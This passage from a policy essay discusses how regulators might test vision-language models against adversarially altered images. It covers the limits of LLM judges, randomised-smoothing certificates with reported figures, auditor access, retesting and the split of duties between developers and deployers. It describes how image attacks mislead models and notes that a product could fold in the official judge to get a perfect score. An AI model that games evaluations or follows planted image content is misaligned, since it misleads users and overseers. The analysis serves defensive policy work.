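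Most of their examples concern language models, where attackers may write any text they like. Faint changes to images are easier to regulate because a rule can limit their size. Open-ended output remains a problem because a caption score can count a serious error as a small one, such as when a model tells a blind person that the white pill in a packet is a sweet.

Testers often use another language model to judge the answers. Rando and colleagues point out that such judges are not as good as human judges and that an attack may fool both the judge and the model. A developer can also build the judge into its product. If the official judge looked for suspicious messages in captions, the product could run the same judge and block everything it flagged. The product would then get a perfect score, but any message the judge missed would still reach users.

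A regulator could test for some harms without a judge. Testers could try to plant links from a secret list in captions, then use a text search to count the captions that contain one. However, outsiders find it much harder to plant exact words than to change the gist of a description, so people would still have to check at least a sample of the other answers.

The right test also depends on the product. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) distinguish what should stay stable ("robustness of what") from what it should withstand ("robustness to what"). A captioning tool might need to keep the main object and any warnings stable when strangers alter the picture, while a radiology aid might need to keep its diagnosis stable across different scanners. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards can settle such choices. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026)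 similarly predicts that the EU's accuracy standards will support correct procedure and leave the main technical and value judgements to developers.

### What a mathematical guarantee would add

Certified robustness would remove the need to agree on which attack to test with, because it is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the result. The most practical method for large models is randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of a picture described earlier. A small change to the picture barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority.

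The proof covers one picture at a time and establishes only that the answer is stable, so a wrong answer can also be certified. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures for which the answer is both correct and provably stable. They estimate the vote from a sample, so each certificate also has a small chance, often set at 0.1%, of being wrong.

The certificate's radius, R, limits the total length of a change, not the change to each pixel value. For a picture with d values, it covers every change within a budget of

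$$\varepsilon = \frac{R}{\sqrt{d}}$$

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported the first three figures in each row below for ImageNet. The last column applies the formula to a 224×224-pixel colour picture, which has 150,528 values.

| Radius R | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Equivalent budget per value |
|---|---|---|---|
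| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.66/255 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 1.3/255 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 2.0/255 |

Even the radius in the last row covers only half of a 4/255 budget, and at that radius the classifier is provably right on about one picture in eight. The guarantee is more useful against concentrated changes. A radius of 1.0 covers changing 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each, or changing a single pixel from black to white.

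More noise gives a larger radius, but it soon hides the picture. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proved that, for the method to work for every classifier, the noise needed for a fixed budget per value must grow with the number of values. It also showed that dividing by √d is close to the best that smoothing can do. Covering 4/255 on one of LLaVA's 336×336 pictures, with 99% of the copies agreeing, would take noise with a standard deviation nearly four times the range from black to white.

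### How far guarantees have reached vision-language models

*Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) certifies the vision encoder. The method averages the encodings of many noisy copies of a picture and guarantees that an altered picture's encoding stays close to the original's. With CLIP and 10,000 copies per picture, certified accuracy on only 50 ImageNet classes was 72.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 50.0% at 1.0. When CLIP picked captions for COCO pictures, certified accuracy at 0.5 was at most 9.3%, compared with 56.1% on ordinary pictures without a guarantee. Many captions resemble each other, so a much smaller shift in the encoding can change which one CLIP picks.

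Xia and colleagues also added the method to LLaVA, using eight copies to keep it fast. Under three attacks at 16/255, caption accuracy rose from 1–3% to 63–71%. This is a good result, but the test used 100 pictures, and no proof covers the captions. The researchers say that certifying a whole model that writes its answer word by word would be difficult and take a lot of computation.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) get round this in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* by certifying a verdict on the answer. A second model sorts LLaVA 1.6's answers into harmful and harmless, and the proof shows that altering the picture within the radius cannot change the majority verdict. This does little to protect an honest user from a false description, because "a bus" is a harmless answer even when the picture shows a dog. They also propose grouping answers that mean the same thing, which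 would suit captions better, but they tested only the harmful or harmless verdict.

Certification took about 38 seconds per picture with 1,000 noisy copies on four A100 chips. With 100 copies, it took 2.8 seconds and gave about 60% of the certified radius. At the slower speed, a laboratory could certify 500 pictures in a little over five hours. But the guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, so the product would also have to take a vote across noisy copies of every user's picture.

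Separate guarantees for pictures and text do not necessarily hold when both are altered. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, show that an attacker can change the result this way while staying within the limit for each. They provide a joint certificate, but again only for a safety filter's verdict.

A regulator could therefore accept certificates as evidence for narrow tasks, such as sorting pictures into a few categories. Requiring them for captions at a perturbation size of 4/255 would effectively ban captioning tools.

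### Who should test, and with what access

A developer knows its model best but has little reason to look hard for failures. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) derives 43 audit requirements from 74 earlier studies and reports how 128 practitioners rated them. The requirements include independent review, control of conflicts of interest, and enough access to support the auditor's conclusion. Practitioners strongly supported 41 of the 43, but nobody has yet tested the full set in real audits.

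Outside testers usually get less access than that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers decide what third parties may see of the most advanced systems, and often only let them send inputs and read outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors also need the weights and information such as how the developer built the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues instead that input-and-output access should be the minimum, because it gives direct evidence of how the system behaves and the same test still works after the developer changes the model's design.

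Testers without access to a model's weights can measure what an outsider could do today with altered images against the finished product, including any hidden filters. Access to the weights lets testers get closer to the worst case, which matters if the weights leak or transfer attacks keep improving. A sensible rule would require both kinds of test for products where a false answer could do serious harm. To protect trade secrets, testers could run their attacks on the developer's own computers and take away only the results.

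### How often to retest

Attacks can improve faster than developers replace their models. In Jia and colleagues' tests, a 2026 attack worked about three times as often on GPT-5.4 as a 2025 attack did, so a certificate based on the 2025 attack would soon have been badly misleading.

Owotogbe and colleagues' requirements include a new assessment after changes in the data, users, attacks, model or conditions of use. Rando and colleagues add that developers often update commercial models without announcing it, so every published result should include the version tested and the date. An annual test would be a reasonable starting point, with an earlier one after a major update or when a much stronger attack appears.

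Somebody would also have to decide which new attacks matter. Tamponi and colleagues propose a shared collection of tests and good practices that grows as developers contribute methods and experience. This would suit altered images, because a fixed list goes out of date and a small firm cannot follow every new paper. But developers should not control what goes into the collection, since they would benefit from keeping the strongest attacks out.

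### Developer or deployer?

The case for proportionate rules already suggested dividing the work between the model's developer and its deployer, giving each the duties it is best placed to carry out. Under the candidate rules, the developer would test the model and supply the warning. The deployer would test the finished product, limit the harm a false answer can do, and choose another model if the risk is still too high.

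This works only if the model's supplier and the firm building on it share the information. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a question for such firms about what ensures that the supplier discloses the model's performance, and what in the contract keeps its accuracy suitable for the firm's purpose. A large customer can negotiate such terms, but a small one usually has to accept the supplier's, so the law would need to require disclosure.

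Dependence on outside suppliers is easy to overlook. It was missing from the list that Owotogbe and colleagues compiled from the literature, and they added it after comments from two practitioners. Under the new requirement, auditors must identify outside models and services and state how limited access to them restricts the audit's conclusion.

Open weights complicate the division of testing duties, because a publisher may have no contract with the firms that use its model and may not know who they are. A publisher could be required to test a popular encoder fully, since one test would serve many products. A student who releases a small experimental model could instead state that nobody has tested it against altered images, and a firm that deployed it would have to test it. A firm that retrains an encoder should test it again, because the publisher's results no longer apply to it.

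### A lesson from Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international scheme in which laboratories evaluate the security of products such as operating systems and smart cards. Microsoft obtained a certificate for Windows 2000 in 2002, based on a US government profile that assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and aimed to stop only casual or accidental breaches. The next year, the Blaster worm infected many computers running Windows 2000. The certificate was accurate, but many buyers faced attackers the profile did not cover.

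A certificate for altered images could mislead buyers in the same way. A captioning tool might pass a test in which someone without the model's weights changes pixel values by 1/255, then fail when a stranger posts a slightly grainier picture. The regulator should therefore set, for each type of product, what attackers know, how much they can change the image and how much computing time they have. The certificate should state these assumptions in words a buyer can understand.

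The difficulty of measuring how well defences work weakens the case for requiring a named technique everywhere or setting a single pass mark. It supports proportionate duties to test and disclose, with required scores only where a regulator can define the failure precisely. It also strengthens the case for securing the surrounding system, because safeguards there are easier to inspect.
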